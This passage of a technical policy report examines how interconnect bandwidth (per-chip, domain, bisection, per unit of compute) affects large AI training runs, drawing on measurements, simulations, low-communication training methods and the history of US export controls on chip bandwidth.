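Each step of a ring all-reduce adds delay, so the total delay grows with the number of chips. With 64 chips, the 126 steps add about 0.1 ms to the 4 ms transfer. With 4,096 chips, the 8,190 steps add 8 ms, twice the transfer time. A balanced binary tree would need only about 24 steps, according to Avesani and colleagues' formula, though they say rings are usually still better for large transfers.

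Layouts also differ in delay for all-to-alls. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) models communication time as a delay plus the message size divided by the link speed. To match measurements, the model had to separate the delay of each round from the time added for each destination. A switched scale-up network did best on both delay and bandwidth, and a full mesh, in which every chip has a direct link to every other, beat a torus on both. The study covers running models, where messages are often small. For training, van Berkel cites a performance model by the research centre IMEC in which delay contributes negligibly.

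Switches that do the adding can speed up all-reduces without any change in bandwidth. Patarasuk and Yuan's limit assumes that the chips do the adding. If the switch does it instead, each chip sends its M bytes once and receives M bytes of totals. Links carry data in both directions at the same time, so the all-reduce can take as little as M/b. For the 64 chips on a switch, that is 2 ms instead of 3.9 ms. NVIDIA's switch chips already contain hardware that speeds up summing and broadcasting, according to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025).

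*INC-MoE* (2026), which applies the method to mixture-of-experts models, attributes the gain to running both phases of an all-reduce at once. With a summing switch, the first phase mostly uses the outgoing direction of each link and the second mostly uses the incoming one, so the two can overlap. For large messages, each phase alone takes as long as it does on a ring. The gain for n chips is therefore at most 2(n − 1)/n, which is 1.5 times for four chips and 1.97 times for 64. Two machines could have identical values for all four candidate units while one performs all-reduces nearly twice as fast. Summing in the switch doesn't speed up ordinary all-to-alls, because their data must arrive unsummed.

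### Hiding communication behind calculation

Chips can often calculate and communicate at the same time. Suppose a training step needs 10 ms of calculation and 4 ms of communication. Without overlap, the step takes 14 ms, and halving the bandwidth raises that to 18 ms. With complete overlap, it takes 10 ms in both cases, and a cap slows the step only if it cuts bandwidth below 40% of the original.

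How much communication can overlap with calculation depends on what the next calculation needs. In data parallelism, the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can sum those while they work on earlier layers. Tensor parallelism allows much less overlap because the next operation usually needs the sum. Expert parallelism is in between. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its newer models, describes dividing the experts into waves. While the chips calculate one wave, they fetch the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. In general use, this ran the models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that didn't combine communication and calculation in this way.

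The report also works out how much bandwidth a chip needs for calculation to completely hide communication. Sending a token to one expert and getting the result back takes 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent the token. The expert performs 6hd operations on it, where d is the expert's internal width (3,072 in the larger model). That is 2d, or 6,144, operations per byte, so the chip needs at least 1 GB/s for every 6.1 trillion operations it performs per second. Bandwidth beyond that brings diminishing returns, and the report recommends that hardware designers aim for this balance.

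By this standard, an H100 at its full 16-bit speed needs about 160 GB/s. Its links inside the server provide 450 GB/s one way, which is enough. Its port to the scale-out network usually provides 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, according to the course slides *Scaling on GPUs*. If the experts were on other servers, that port would limit the chip to about 31% of its peak speed. This calculation covers only the forward pass, but the backward pass does roughly twice the arithmetic and also sends the data both ways again, so training should need bandwidth of the same order.

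This is the best argument so far for capping bandwidth per unit of compute, because the 160 GB/s that suffices for an H100 would slow down a chip with four times the computing speed. But the threshold depends on the model, since an expert half as wide would need twice the bandwidth.

### How much bisection bandwidth does a large run need?

Van Berkel applies the same reasoning to a whole cluster. "Bisection intensity" is the number of useful operations in training divided by the number of bytes that cross the bisection. One update on a batch of T tokens takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and van Berkel assumes that 12 bytes per parameter cross the middle. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves

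bisection intensity = 6T/12

Van Berkel treats a batch of a million tokens as typical for a model with a trillion parameters, which gives 500,000 operations per byte. For communication to take no longer than calculation, a cluster's bisection bandwidth must be at least its useful computing speed divided by this number.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s that sustain 40% of their peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, needs about 79 TB/s of bisection bandwidth. A non-blocking network with a 50 GB/s port for each chip would supply 100,000 × 50 GB/s ÷ 2 = 2,500 TB/s, about 32 times as much. Even at the 7:1 oversubscription of Meta's Llama 3 network, the cluster would have about 360 TB/s. On this estimate, a cap on bisection bandwidth would slow the training of a dense model only if it were very tight.

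The arithmetic is right, but two of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Twelve bytes per parameter is probably too many. Gradients take two or four bytes per parameter, depending on precision, and have to cross only once in each direction, or about twice with a ring, so the total is two to eight bytes each way. The batch of a million tokens is probably too small for a cluster of this size. If the text comes in sequences of 8,192 tokens, the batch contains only about 120 sequences. Unless sequences are split, that is enough for only about 120 copies of the model, each spread over some 800 chips. A batch of ten million tokens would reduce the bisection requirement tenfold.

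Van Berkel's bisection bandwidth for the ground network is also uncertain by a factor of two, because the ½ in the formula represents halving the network according to the text but 2:1 oversubscription according to the table. The uncertainty doesn't affect the intensity.

More seriously, the intensity doesn't account for the limit set by each machine's own links. Van Berkel's ground-based example has 8,000 racks, each with a full copy of the trillion-parameter model and 7.2 TB/s of bandwidth to the other racks. The gradients take up at least 2 TB at 16-bit precision, so by the all-reduce formula each update needs at least 0.56 seconds of communication. The calculation for a million tokens takes 3 ms at the speed van Berkel assumes, so with a full copy in every rack the network would limit training by a wide margin. The bisection formula gives a communication time of only 0.4 ms, and van Berkel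 concludes that the network doesn't limit training on the ground. Spreading each copy over about 200 racks would solve the problem, because each rack would then sum only a two-hundredth of the gradients.

The same comparison works for any cluster. M is now the size of all the gradients. If each copy of the model occupies g chips, each chip sums only M/g bytes, which takes about 2M/(gb). Sending the gradients across the bisection takes at least M/B. The two times are equal when B = gb/2, which is the bisection bandwidth of a non-blocking network divided by the number of copies. With 200 copies, the bisection bandwidth could in principle fall to 0.5% of its non-blocking value before it became the bottleneck.

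Dividing the 100,000 H100s among 200 copies of the model gives each copy 500 chips. Summing the gradients of a trillion-parameter model through 50 GB/s ports takes 0.16 seconds, and the calculation for a million tokens takes 0.15 seconds. The ports would be busy for almost the whole update, so halving their speed would double its length. Halving the bisection bandwidth of a non-blocking network would not lengthen the update, provided the chips ordered their transfers well. Data parallelism in a dense model is therefore limited by the per-chip bandwidth of the scale-out port, which is 50 GB/s, rather than the 900 GB/s on the H100's data sheet.

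Mixture-of-experts models come much closer to needing the full bisection bandwidth. Even if all the experts in each copy of the model are close together, the cluster has to sum the gradients of every parameter, while each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. If that fraction is a tenth, the bisection intensity also falls to a tenth. If the experts are spread over the entire cluster, a quarter of all the bytes sent cross the middle in each direction. At DeepSeek's 6,144 operations per byte sent, that is about 25,000 operations per byte crossing each way.

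| Training run on 100,000 H100s | Operations per crossing byte | Bisection bandwidth needed | Share of a non-blocking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, batch of 10 million tokens | 5,000,000 | 8 TB/s | 0.3% |
| Dense model, batch of 1 million tokens | 500,000 | 79 TB/s | 3% |
| Mixture of experts, a tenth of parameters active, gradients only, batch of 1 million tokens | 50,000 | 790 TB/s | 32% |
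| Mixture of experts, experts spread over the whole cluster | about 25,000 | 1,600 TB/s | 64% |

The first three rows are probably too high because they use van Berkel's 12 bytes per parameter. Nobody is likely to build the machine in the last row, since each chip would have to send about 64 GB/s through a 50 GB/s port. A builder would instead divide the experts among a smaller group of chips with faster links, where the experts' traffic would no longer count towards the cluster's bisection.

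## What do measurements show about bandwidth and training speed?

Formulas for all-reduces and all-to-alls give the time a link needs if it is always busy and nothing else delays the transfer. In real runs, chips do some of their communication while they calculate, and engineers rearrange the work when a link is slow, so halving a link's speed rarely doubles the training time. In most of the experiments and simulations described here, a fourfold or eightfold change in one kind of bandwidth changed training speed by a factor of 1.1 to 2.6.

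### Slower network ports on the same chips

In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on H100s with 400 Gb/s network cards, then limited the same cards to 100 Gb/s in software and trained again. The chips, the links inside each server and the model stayed the same.

The experiments used two ways of dividing the work. In the first, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a share of the parameters and fetches the rest from the other chips as needed. The second adds tensor parallelism inside each server.

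| Method | Chips | Speed at 400 Gb/s divided by speed at 100 Gb/s | Speed left after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded data parallelism | 24 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Sharded data parallelism, with offloading | 8 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Sharded data and tensor parallelism | 16 | 2.4 | 42% |
| Sharded data and tensor parallelism, with offloading | 8 | 1.5 | 67% |

If communication never overlaps with calculation, cutting bandwidth to a quarter quadruples network time, so each training step grows by three times the original network time. A step-time ratio of 2.4 would then mean that the network took up about 47% of each step at full bandwidth, and a ratio of 1.3 would mean about 10%.

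Eight H100s don't have enough memory to train this model, so in the eight-chip rows TRANSIT, the software that the paper introduces, keeps the overflow in the server's slower ordinary memory. Reading that memory adds time that doesn't depend on the network, which brings the ratio closer to one. Chip count therefore doesn't explain all of the fall from 2.4 to 1.5.

A builder could also respond to a cap by offloading. At 100 Gb/s, each of the eight chips that offloaded performed 161 trillion operations per second, compared with 112 trillion for each of the 16 chips that didn't. But the 16 chips together performed about 1,800 trillion, compared with about 1,300 trillion for the eight. Offloading could therefore save chip-hours for a builder with slow ports, but training would not finish sooner.

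The experiment poses a problem for a cap on per-chip link bandwidth if that figure covers all of a chip's links, because the total can fall much less than training speed does. On the cluster with the slower internal links, each chip had 300 GB/s inside the server and 100 GB/s through its network card, counting both directions. Slowing the card to a quarter of its speed lowers the chip's total from 400 to 325 GB/s, or by 19%. On the cluster with 900 GB/s inside each server, it lowers the total by only 7.5%. Training speed can fall by more than half because the sharded data has to go through the card, however fast the other links are.

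Totals for a whole cluster can be even more misleading. In another test, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, on 64 H100s in 16 servers and slowed the network cards in one server to 100 Gb/s. This cut the cluster's total port bandwidth by less than 5% and its bisection bandwidth by less than 10%, but training speed fell by half because every chip had to wait for the slow server. If bandwidth is uneven, the slowest server's bandwidth is a better guide to training speed than any total.

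All of these measurements come from runs on 64 chips or fewer. Large training runs use thousands of chips, with bigger batches and more kinds of parallelism, so the ratios are probably different at that scale.

### A large model on chips with slower links

To comply with US export rules, NVIDIA made the H800, a version of the H100 with the links inside the server slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company designed the model and the software around the slower links.

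The team avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient at this link speed. They used pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and scheduled the experts' all-to-all communication to run while the chip did other calculations. They also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which halved that traffic.

DeepSeek's most unusual change was to the model itself. Each H800 could send 200 GB/s to chips in its own server but only 50 GB/s to other servers, or about 160 and 40 GB/s in practice. DeepSeek divided the model's 256 experts into eight groups and put each group on one server. Each token uses eight experts, and the routing rule limits them to at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then pass copies to the right chips. The rule therefore reduces the maximum number of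 crossings per token from eight to four.

These measures sometimes prevented a token from going to the eight experts that scored highest for it. Handling the communication also occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processors, which could otherwise have been calculating.

The cluster still trained quickly, processing 273 billion tokens a day. Each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.7% of its 16-bit peak. That is near the bottom of the 40% to 70% range Van Berkel cites for large training runs. The percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high.

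Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same software on H100s, so nobody can read the cost of the slower links from their results. The closest thing to a comparison is in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, which reports 368 trillion operations per second for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s, also with 8-bit arithmetic. By that comparison, the chip with less than half the link bandwidth was 17% faster. (It was 5% faster by DeepSeek's stricter count, which leaves out the half of the attention calculation that a language model doesn't need.)

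That doesn't show that links are unimportant, because the two runs used different software and numbers of chips, and the H100 test forced an even spread of tokens over the experts, which should have made training easier. It does suggest that software can affect training speed as much as a 2.25-fold difference in per-chip link bandwidth. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that, on identical hardware with 480 to 1,440 chips, its methods for reducing and hiding communication trained a mixture-of-experts model 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training program.

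This means a cap set by testing today's software will probably be too loose for next year's software. It also means the H800 run is weak evidence against per-chip caps in general. The H800 kept its full computing speed and had ordinary network cards. Its 400 GB/s inside the server is still a lot of bandwidth, and a much lower limit could have had a much larger effect.

### Faster links or larger domains?

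Real machines seldom differ only in their links. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems process about three times as many tokens per chip as the H100. Their links are faster and can join 72 chips in one domain, but the paper attributes the gain to memory bandwidth, computing speed and a new 8-bit number format.

Comparing two current systems is no easier. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measured training speed on B300 chips in domains of eight and compared the results with published ones for GB200s in domains of 72. Some of the published speeds were higher, but the chips, models, batches and software all differed, and the paper notes that the comparison isn't direct.

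Simulations can change one thing at a time. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of training that calculates how long each operation takes on a given machine and searches for the best way to divide the work. Its predictions were within 10% when checked against real training on 64 H100s. The paper applies it to three language models: one with 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, based on unofficial estimates of GPT-4; a hypothetical one with 29 trillion parameters and 128 experts; and GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters.

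| Change to the simulated machine | 1.8T, 16 experts | 29T, 128 experts | 175B, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up bandwidth × 8 | 2.62 times as fast | 1.9 | 1.59 |
| Scale-out bandwidth × 8 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Computing speed × 8 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 2.73 |
| Memory bandwidth × 16 | 4.2 | 3.24 | 2.63 |

The first two rows are for a network of fast domains joined by slower links. The last two are for a "flat" network, in which all links are equally fast.

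Over an eightfold increase in scale-up bandwidth, each doubling made training faster by an average of 38% for the 1.8-trillion-parameter model and 17% for the dense model. The early doublings helped most. Going from 450 to 900 GB/s in each direction, roughly from an H100 to a B200, made the larger-domain version of the first machine 1.6 times as fast. A cap at the H100's level would therefore slow mixture-of-experts training much more than a cap at four times that level.

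The effect of scale-out bandwidth depended almost entirely on the size of the domain. With 64 chips per domain, the 1.8-trillion-parameter model's experts had to exchange some tokens over the scale-out network, and increasing that network's bandwidth produced the gain of 1.36 in the table. With 128 chips per domain, all the experts' traffic stayed inside the domain, and the same increase improved speed by only about 1%.

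Tithi and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for domain size when they varied it from 8 to 1,024 chips in a cluster of 8,192. Speed improved markedly once the domain was large enough to hold the experts' traffic. Beyond that size, the traffic left on the scale-out network took less than 1% of the running time, and larger domains added little speed. With a 100 GB/s scale-out network, the threshold was around 64 chips for the model with 16 experts and 512 chips for the model with 128 experts. Domains of this scale are now plausible. According to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), Huawei has announced an optical domain of up to 384 chips with more than a petabit per second of total bandwidth.

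Aggregate domain bandwidth doubles whether a domain has twice as many chips or links that are twice as fast. In the simulation, adding chips to a domain speeds up training until the experts fit in it, and hardly at all after that. Faster links continue to help, though each increase helps less than the one before.

For dense models, the benefit of a larger domain depends on the size of the whole cluster. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) compares domains of eight and 32 chips for a model with 480 billion parameters. With about 8,000 chips, the larger domains made little difference. With about 32,000, each chip ran at 87% of the reference speed in the larger domains and 68% in the smaller ones, so the larger domains were 28% faster. The reference speed is the speed per chip in a cluster of about 16,000 chips with domains of 32. The results are probably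 simulated, since the paper uses a calibrated simulator for much of its evaluation.

This is because a bigger cluster has to divide the same batch of text more finely. Adding more copies of the model leaves each pipeline with less work to keep it full and makes the gradient all-reduces harder to overlap with computation. Larger domains let the builder use more tensor parallelism instead. But one broken chip can stop its whole tensor-parallel group. With groups of 64 chips, failures in 0.1% of the chips reduce the usable part of the cluster to 94%.

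The computing-speed results show that bandwidth per unit of compute doesn't measure capability by itself, because training can speed up whether the ratio rises or falls. Making the simulated chips eight times as fast without changing their links cut the ratio to an eighth. Yet on the network with slower links between domains, the 1.8-trillion-parameter model trained 1.4 times as fast with domains of 64 and 1.59 times as fast with domains of 128. Faster links also speed up training, but they raise the ratio. The ratio may still be useful for telling how well balanced a chip is.

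These numbers come from a model that assumes the builder finds the best set-up for every machine, which many builders won't do. On simulated networks with slower links between domains, the worst of the top 5,000 set-ups was up to 80% slower than the best. Overlapping communication with computation also mattered more for the dense model than its modest need for bandwidth would suggest. Without overlap, the dense model ran up to 43% slower, compared with about 15% for the mixture-of-experts models. Dense training can therefore tolerate slow links partly because good software keeps the chips computing while data moves.

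### Is bisection bandwidth the "dominant determinant"?

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) includes a dictionary of metrics that calls bisection bandwidth "the dominant determinant of distributed training scalability", but the entry gives no experiment or citation to support this. The dictionary also has a second entry for bisection bandwidth. Both entries describe the capacity across the network's worst cut, but the second entry's formula gives half the value of the first, so a regulator who took a definition from the dictionary could be wrong by a factor of two.

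In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues reported an "effective bisection bandwidth" of 892 GB/s for pipeline traffic and about 13 TB/s for gradients when training a trillion-parameter model with Megatron-LM on 3,072 A100s. These figures describe how fast data crossed the network during one run. The researchers didn't vary the network's capacity, so the figures don't show how much slower training would have been with less capacity.

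Tithi and colleagues come closer to a test when they compare the flat network with one that has the same chips and scale-up links but an eighth of the scale-out bandwidth. The flat network should have about eight times the bisection bandwidth, which is the bandwidth between the two halves of the cluster. For the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, the two networks performed about the same up to 4,096 chips. Beyond that, the flat network had a 30% advantage, because more of the traffic had to leave the scale-up domains. Its advantage was also about 30% for the 29-trillion-parameter model. Since eight times the bisection bandwidth made a difference of only zero to 30%, it doesn't seem to be a dominant influence on training speed, at least compared with the effect of scale-up links.

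An experiment at DeepSeek shows how much it matters which links the measure counts. Zhao and colleagues trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with two network layouts. The first was a single connected fat tree. In the second, each of a server's eight chips was on a different network, called a plane, and the eight planes had no direct links to each other. Data moved between planes through the fast links inside a server.

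If every plane is non-blocking and the measure counts all links, both layouts have a bisection bandwidth of about 51 TB/s one way. If the measure counts only the scale-out network, the separate planes have a bisection bandwidth of zero, because an official could put the chips of four planes in one half and the chips of the other four in the other. Yet the two layouts trained at 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens a day, a difference within the measurement error. A cap on the bisection bandwidth of the scale-out network could in principle set no limit on a machine with separate planes.

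Network researchers questioned bisection bandwidth long before large language models existed. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues calculated the exact bisection bandwidth of 115 small networks and compared it with the throughput each could sustain under difficult traffic, in which servers exchange data with partners as far away as possible. Bisection bandwidth predicted throughput accurately for five of the eight families of networks. Where it was wrong, the average error was 7.6% and the largest was 56.3%.

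A regulator might accept an average error of 7.6%. But that figure comes from networks with at most about 20 nodes, because exact calculation is impractical for larger ones. In larger networks, the researchers used the sparsest cut they could find, a measure that had done better than bisection in the small ones, and it differed from throughput by up to a factor of three. They also tested HyperX networks, which are designed around a chosen bisection bandwidth. Networks built to the same value performed very differently, and one with 648 servers reached only 45% of the throughput of a random network made from the same equipment.

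*High Throughput Data Center Topology Design* (2013) found that bisection bandwidth can fall while throughput stays the same. As the capacity between two groups of switches is reduced, bisection bandwidth starts to fall once that capacity is less than half of the network's total. Throughput is at first limited by the total capacity and the length of the network's paths, so it drops only when the share between the groups is down to roughly one divided by the average path length. A builder could therefore give up some bisection bandwidth to satisfy a cap without losing throughput.

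Neither paper studied AI training. The tests used synthetic traffic, except for some by Abdu Jyothi and colleagues that used traffic from Facebook's ordinary data centres. Training traffic is more regular, and engineers can plan its routes in advance, so bisection bandwidth could predict training speed better or worse than it predicted throughput in these studies.

The 2014 study also suggests a better measure, which is the rate at which a network can carry all-to-all traffic. A network that can carry all-to-all traffic at a certain rate can carry any other pattern at no less than half that rate, provided no server sends or receives more than its share. An all-to-all test therefore guarantees a minimum rate for other traffic, which a bisection figure can't do. A computer can also efficiently calculate the throughput for a given network and traffic pattern, but it can't efficiently find the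 worst cut.

Newer designs may make a single bisection bandwidth figure harder to state, because the bandwidth may change as links are rewired during training. *MixNet* (2025) describes a network that rewires some of its optical links while a mixture-of-experts model trains. In simulations with 400 Gb/s links and up to 32,768 chips, training was about as fast as on a non-blocking fat tree.

Bisection bandwidth could still matter a lot if it is extremely low. Van Berkel calls it "an incomplete predictor" because most communication doesn't fill the bisection, but uses it to estimate that training on the 8,000 satellites would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than on the ground.

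Even here, each satellite's own links are probably a tighter limit than the bisection. If each satellite holds a full copy of the model, summing the gradients through those links takes at least 53 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds by the bisection estimate. The bisection becomes the bottleneck only if each copy is spread across more than about 270 satellites.

### Training with less communication

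All of these results assume that the copies of a model exchange gradients after every update, but low-communication training methods exchange data less often. Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many updates without communicating with the others. The groups then share the changes in their parameters, a second optimizer uses the average change to update a common model, and every group continues from that model. With eight groups and 500 updates between exchanges, DiLoCo roughly matched the quality of ordinary training on models of up to 400 million parameters.

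In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s training 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each exchange of gradients took 0.16 seconds through 50 GB/s ports. With one exchange every 500 updates, ports with 1/500 of that bandwidth, or 0.1 GB/s, would keep the average communication time per update the same. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times, which spreads out the traffic, and uses 4-bit numbers to reduce the total further.

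Charles and colleagues (2025) tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that quality tends to fall as the number of copies rises, although the drop is smaller for larger models. Training with 200 copies therefore may not work as well as training with eight. A developer can make up for lower quality with more training, so avoiding a bandwidth cap may require extra computing rather than lead to a worse model.

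In 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a 600th of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The run showed that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but it is much weaker evidence about models that take hundreds of times as many operations to train.

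DiLoCo reduces the traffic between copies of the model, which crosses between distant parts of a cluster, or between pods under a proposed agreement. It doesn't reduce the traffic from tensor and expert parallelism inside each copy. DiLoCo could therefore make a cap on the bisection bandwidth of a whole cluster or on inter-pod bandwidth much less effective, while a cap on scale-up links would keep most of its effect.

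How much a cap on bandwidth between pods still constrains training depends mainly on whether a full copy of the model fits in one pod. If a pod can hold and train a copy at a useful speed, its owner can join many pods with slow links. If the pod is too small, tensor, pipeline or expert traffic also has to cross between pods, and exchanging gradients less often doesn't remove that traffic. The number of chips in a pod may therefore matter as much as the bandwidth between pods.

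### Evidence for each unit

| Unit | What the results support | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Per-chip link bandwidth | It affects training speed, especially for mixture-of-experts models, but scale-up and scale-out links need separate figures | The same model and software on H800s and H100s |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth | It matters until the experts' traffic fits in the domain, and for dense models mainly in very large clusters | The same chips in real domains of different sizes, with link speed fixed |
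| Bisection bandwidth | It matters if heavy traffic crosses the middle, but large changes can have little effect | A large training run repeated with only the oversubscription ratio changed |
| Bandwidth per unit of compute | It shows whether a chip's links are likely to hold it back, but not how fast the chip can train a model | Chips with equal ratios and different speeds, on the same training run |

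The evidence is strongest for a cap on per-chip bandwidth that states which links it covers. Kim and colleagues changed one kind of link on real hardware, and Tithi and colleagues changed each kind separately in simulations. For the other three units, the evidence comes from simulations, small networks or comparisons of machines that differ in several ways at once.

For policy, the most important gap in these measurements is at low bandwidths. The simulations cover only the H100's link speed and above, but a cap meant to prevent large training runs would have to be lower, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Kim and colleagues cut bandwidth to a quarter, the largest reduction in any of the hardware experiments, but only for network cards. None of the experiments gradually slowed the links inside a domain until large-scale training became impractical.

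## What happened when the United States capped bandwidth per chip?

From October 2022, American companies needed a licence to sell China a chip that had both fast links and a high computing speed. NVIDIA slowed the links on its chips, kept their computing speed and continued selling them to China. A year later the government dropped bandwidth from the licensing test. It has since brought bandwidth back only partly, through a private notice to NVIDIA in 2025 and a January 2026 rule that requires exporters to declare a chip's bandwidth.

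### Limits on single links

The United States limited the speed of links between computers long before it limited AI chips. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of sensitive civilian product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 4A003.g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external connections that carry more than 2 GB/s in one direction per link.

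The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) reprints some older entries of the same kind, which apply to fewer countries. One covers equipment that links computers at more than 80 MB/s. Another covers microprocessors with more than one port for connecting directly to other processors at 2.5 MB/s. A third covers assemblies designed to combine 16 or more processors and sets no bandwidth threshold.

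These limits are now far below ordinary network speeds. A 400 Gb/s network port, which is common today, carries 50 GB/s each way, 25 times the limit in 4A003.g. Exceptions help keep the 80 MB/s entry from covering nearly every modern network. They include internal connections, passive parts and some kinds of network interface, and 4A003.g has similar ones.

Even an up-to-date limit per link would not cap a chip's total bandwidth, because a designer can add more links. The limit also requires a definition of a link. The PCIe connection between an H100 and the rest of its server has 16 lanes of about 4 GB/s each way, so it could count as one link of 64 GB/s or as 16 links of 4 GB/s.

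### What the 2022 rule counted

The October 2022 rule avoided this problem by adding up the bandwidth of all of a chip's links. It created ECCN 3A090, which covered only chips with both an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 GB/s or more and a computing score of at least 4,800. The score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, which officials would normally refuse.

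The details of the bandwidth condition are mostly well chosen:

- The rate was two-way, so a maker couldn't halve it by counting only one direction.
- It left out traffic to volatile memory, the working memory next to the processor. NVIDIA's A100 exchanges about 2,000 GB/s with its memory, so this traffic alone would have put the chip at more than three times the limit.
- The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate. A maker could therefore not comply with a software lock that the buyer could remove.
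- The rate was the highest that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

The last detail made the rule easy to apply, since an official needed only the brochure. But it also meant that nobody had to test a chip, and the rule didn't explain which connections counted toward the total. One commenter on the rule asked BIS to define the rate and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs.

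The rule set no bandwidth limit for a server or a cluster. It covered a computer if any single chip inside exceeded the limits, so a server with eight A100s needed a licence, but a machine with any number of slightly slower chips did not. The chip limits also did not apply to the switches that connect chips into a cluster. When asked about parts for routers and switches, BIS replied that it had not intended the new controls to apply to telecommunications equipment.

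A lower tier, ECCN 3A991.p, covered chips with a link rate of at least 150 GB/s or a computing speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second. Meeting either threshold was enough, so the tier was very broad, but its anti-terrorism controls applied mainly to Iran, Syria and North Korea and didn't stop ordinary sales to China.

### NVIDIA's slower links

The limits matched the A100, then NVIDIA's main AI chip in data centres. The A100's fast links carry exactly 600 GB/s and its computing score is 4,992. In November 2022 NVIDIA introduced the A800, an A100 with its fast links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with links of 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. NVIDIA also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training AI models. Its speed on the 16-bit and 8-bit numbers used in training stayed the same.

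The bandwidths below include the PCIe connection as well as the fast links, because the phrase "all inputs and outputs" seems to require it. The last chip, the H20, came out after the October 2023 rule.

| Chip | Computing score | All links, two-way | Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Licence for China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | No | Yes |
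| H100 | 15,824 | 1,028 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 528 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 GB/s | No | No |

The H800's computing score was more than three times the 2022 threshold, but Chinese companies could buy it without a licence because its links were 72 GB/s below the bandwidth threshold. DeepSeek later trained a model on 2,048 of these chips, showing how much good software could make up for the slower links.

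In October 2023 BIS concluded that chips just below the limits offered "nearly comparable" training capability, and it rewrote ECCN 3A090 without a bandwidth condition. The new version uses total processing performance (TPP), which is essentially the old computing score more exactly defined, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its interconnect bandwidth. The performance density measure covers smaller chips with a lot of computing power for their area, so that buyers can't get around the TPP limit by ordering more of them.

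But in the same document, BIS tells the commenter who wanted the transfer rate defined that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. The revised entry doesn't contain the parameter, although the lower tier still has the 150 GB/s figure. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft.

Commenters had found the computing measure at least as confusing as the bandwidth measure. One pointed out that the rule didn't define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed and worked out objective criteria for TPP with its technical advisory committee, but it dropped the bandwidth measure. Part of its stated aim was to simplify the calculations. That is a fair reason to prefer one number to two, but it isn't evidence that link bandwidth is unimportant for training.

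### Was the unit at fault?

Two weaknesses in the rule other than its choice of metric explain most of what happened with the A800 and H800, so these chips are weak evidence against capping per-chip bandwidth.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both the performance limit and the bandwidth limit. A chipmaker could therefore avoid the rule by staying below one limit, then raise the other figure without limit. In 2023, BIS removed the bandwidth limit, which could only make the rule cover more chips. That change would have caught the H800 whichever bandwidth unit BIS had used in 2022.

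Replacing "and" with "or" would have covered all five chips in the table, but also many products that have little to do with AI training. A large server processor from AMD has 128 PCIe lanes with a combined two-way rate of about 1,000 GB/s, well over the 600 GB/s limit. The computing condition kept such processors out of the rule. A usable "or" rule would need a much higher bandwidth limit or a list of exempt products.

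The cap was also too high. NVIDIA had to remove only a third of the A100's link bandwidth, and the remaining 400 GB/s was still enough for a large training run. Under a limit of 150 GB/s, the figure in the rule's lower tier, the H800's PCIe connection would have used 128 GB/s and left only 22 GB/s for its fast links. That would probably have hurt training far more, though nobody seems to have tested such a chip on a large run.

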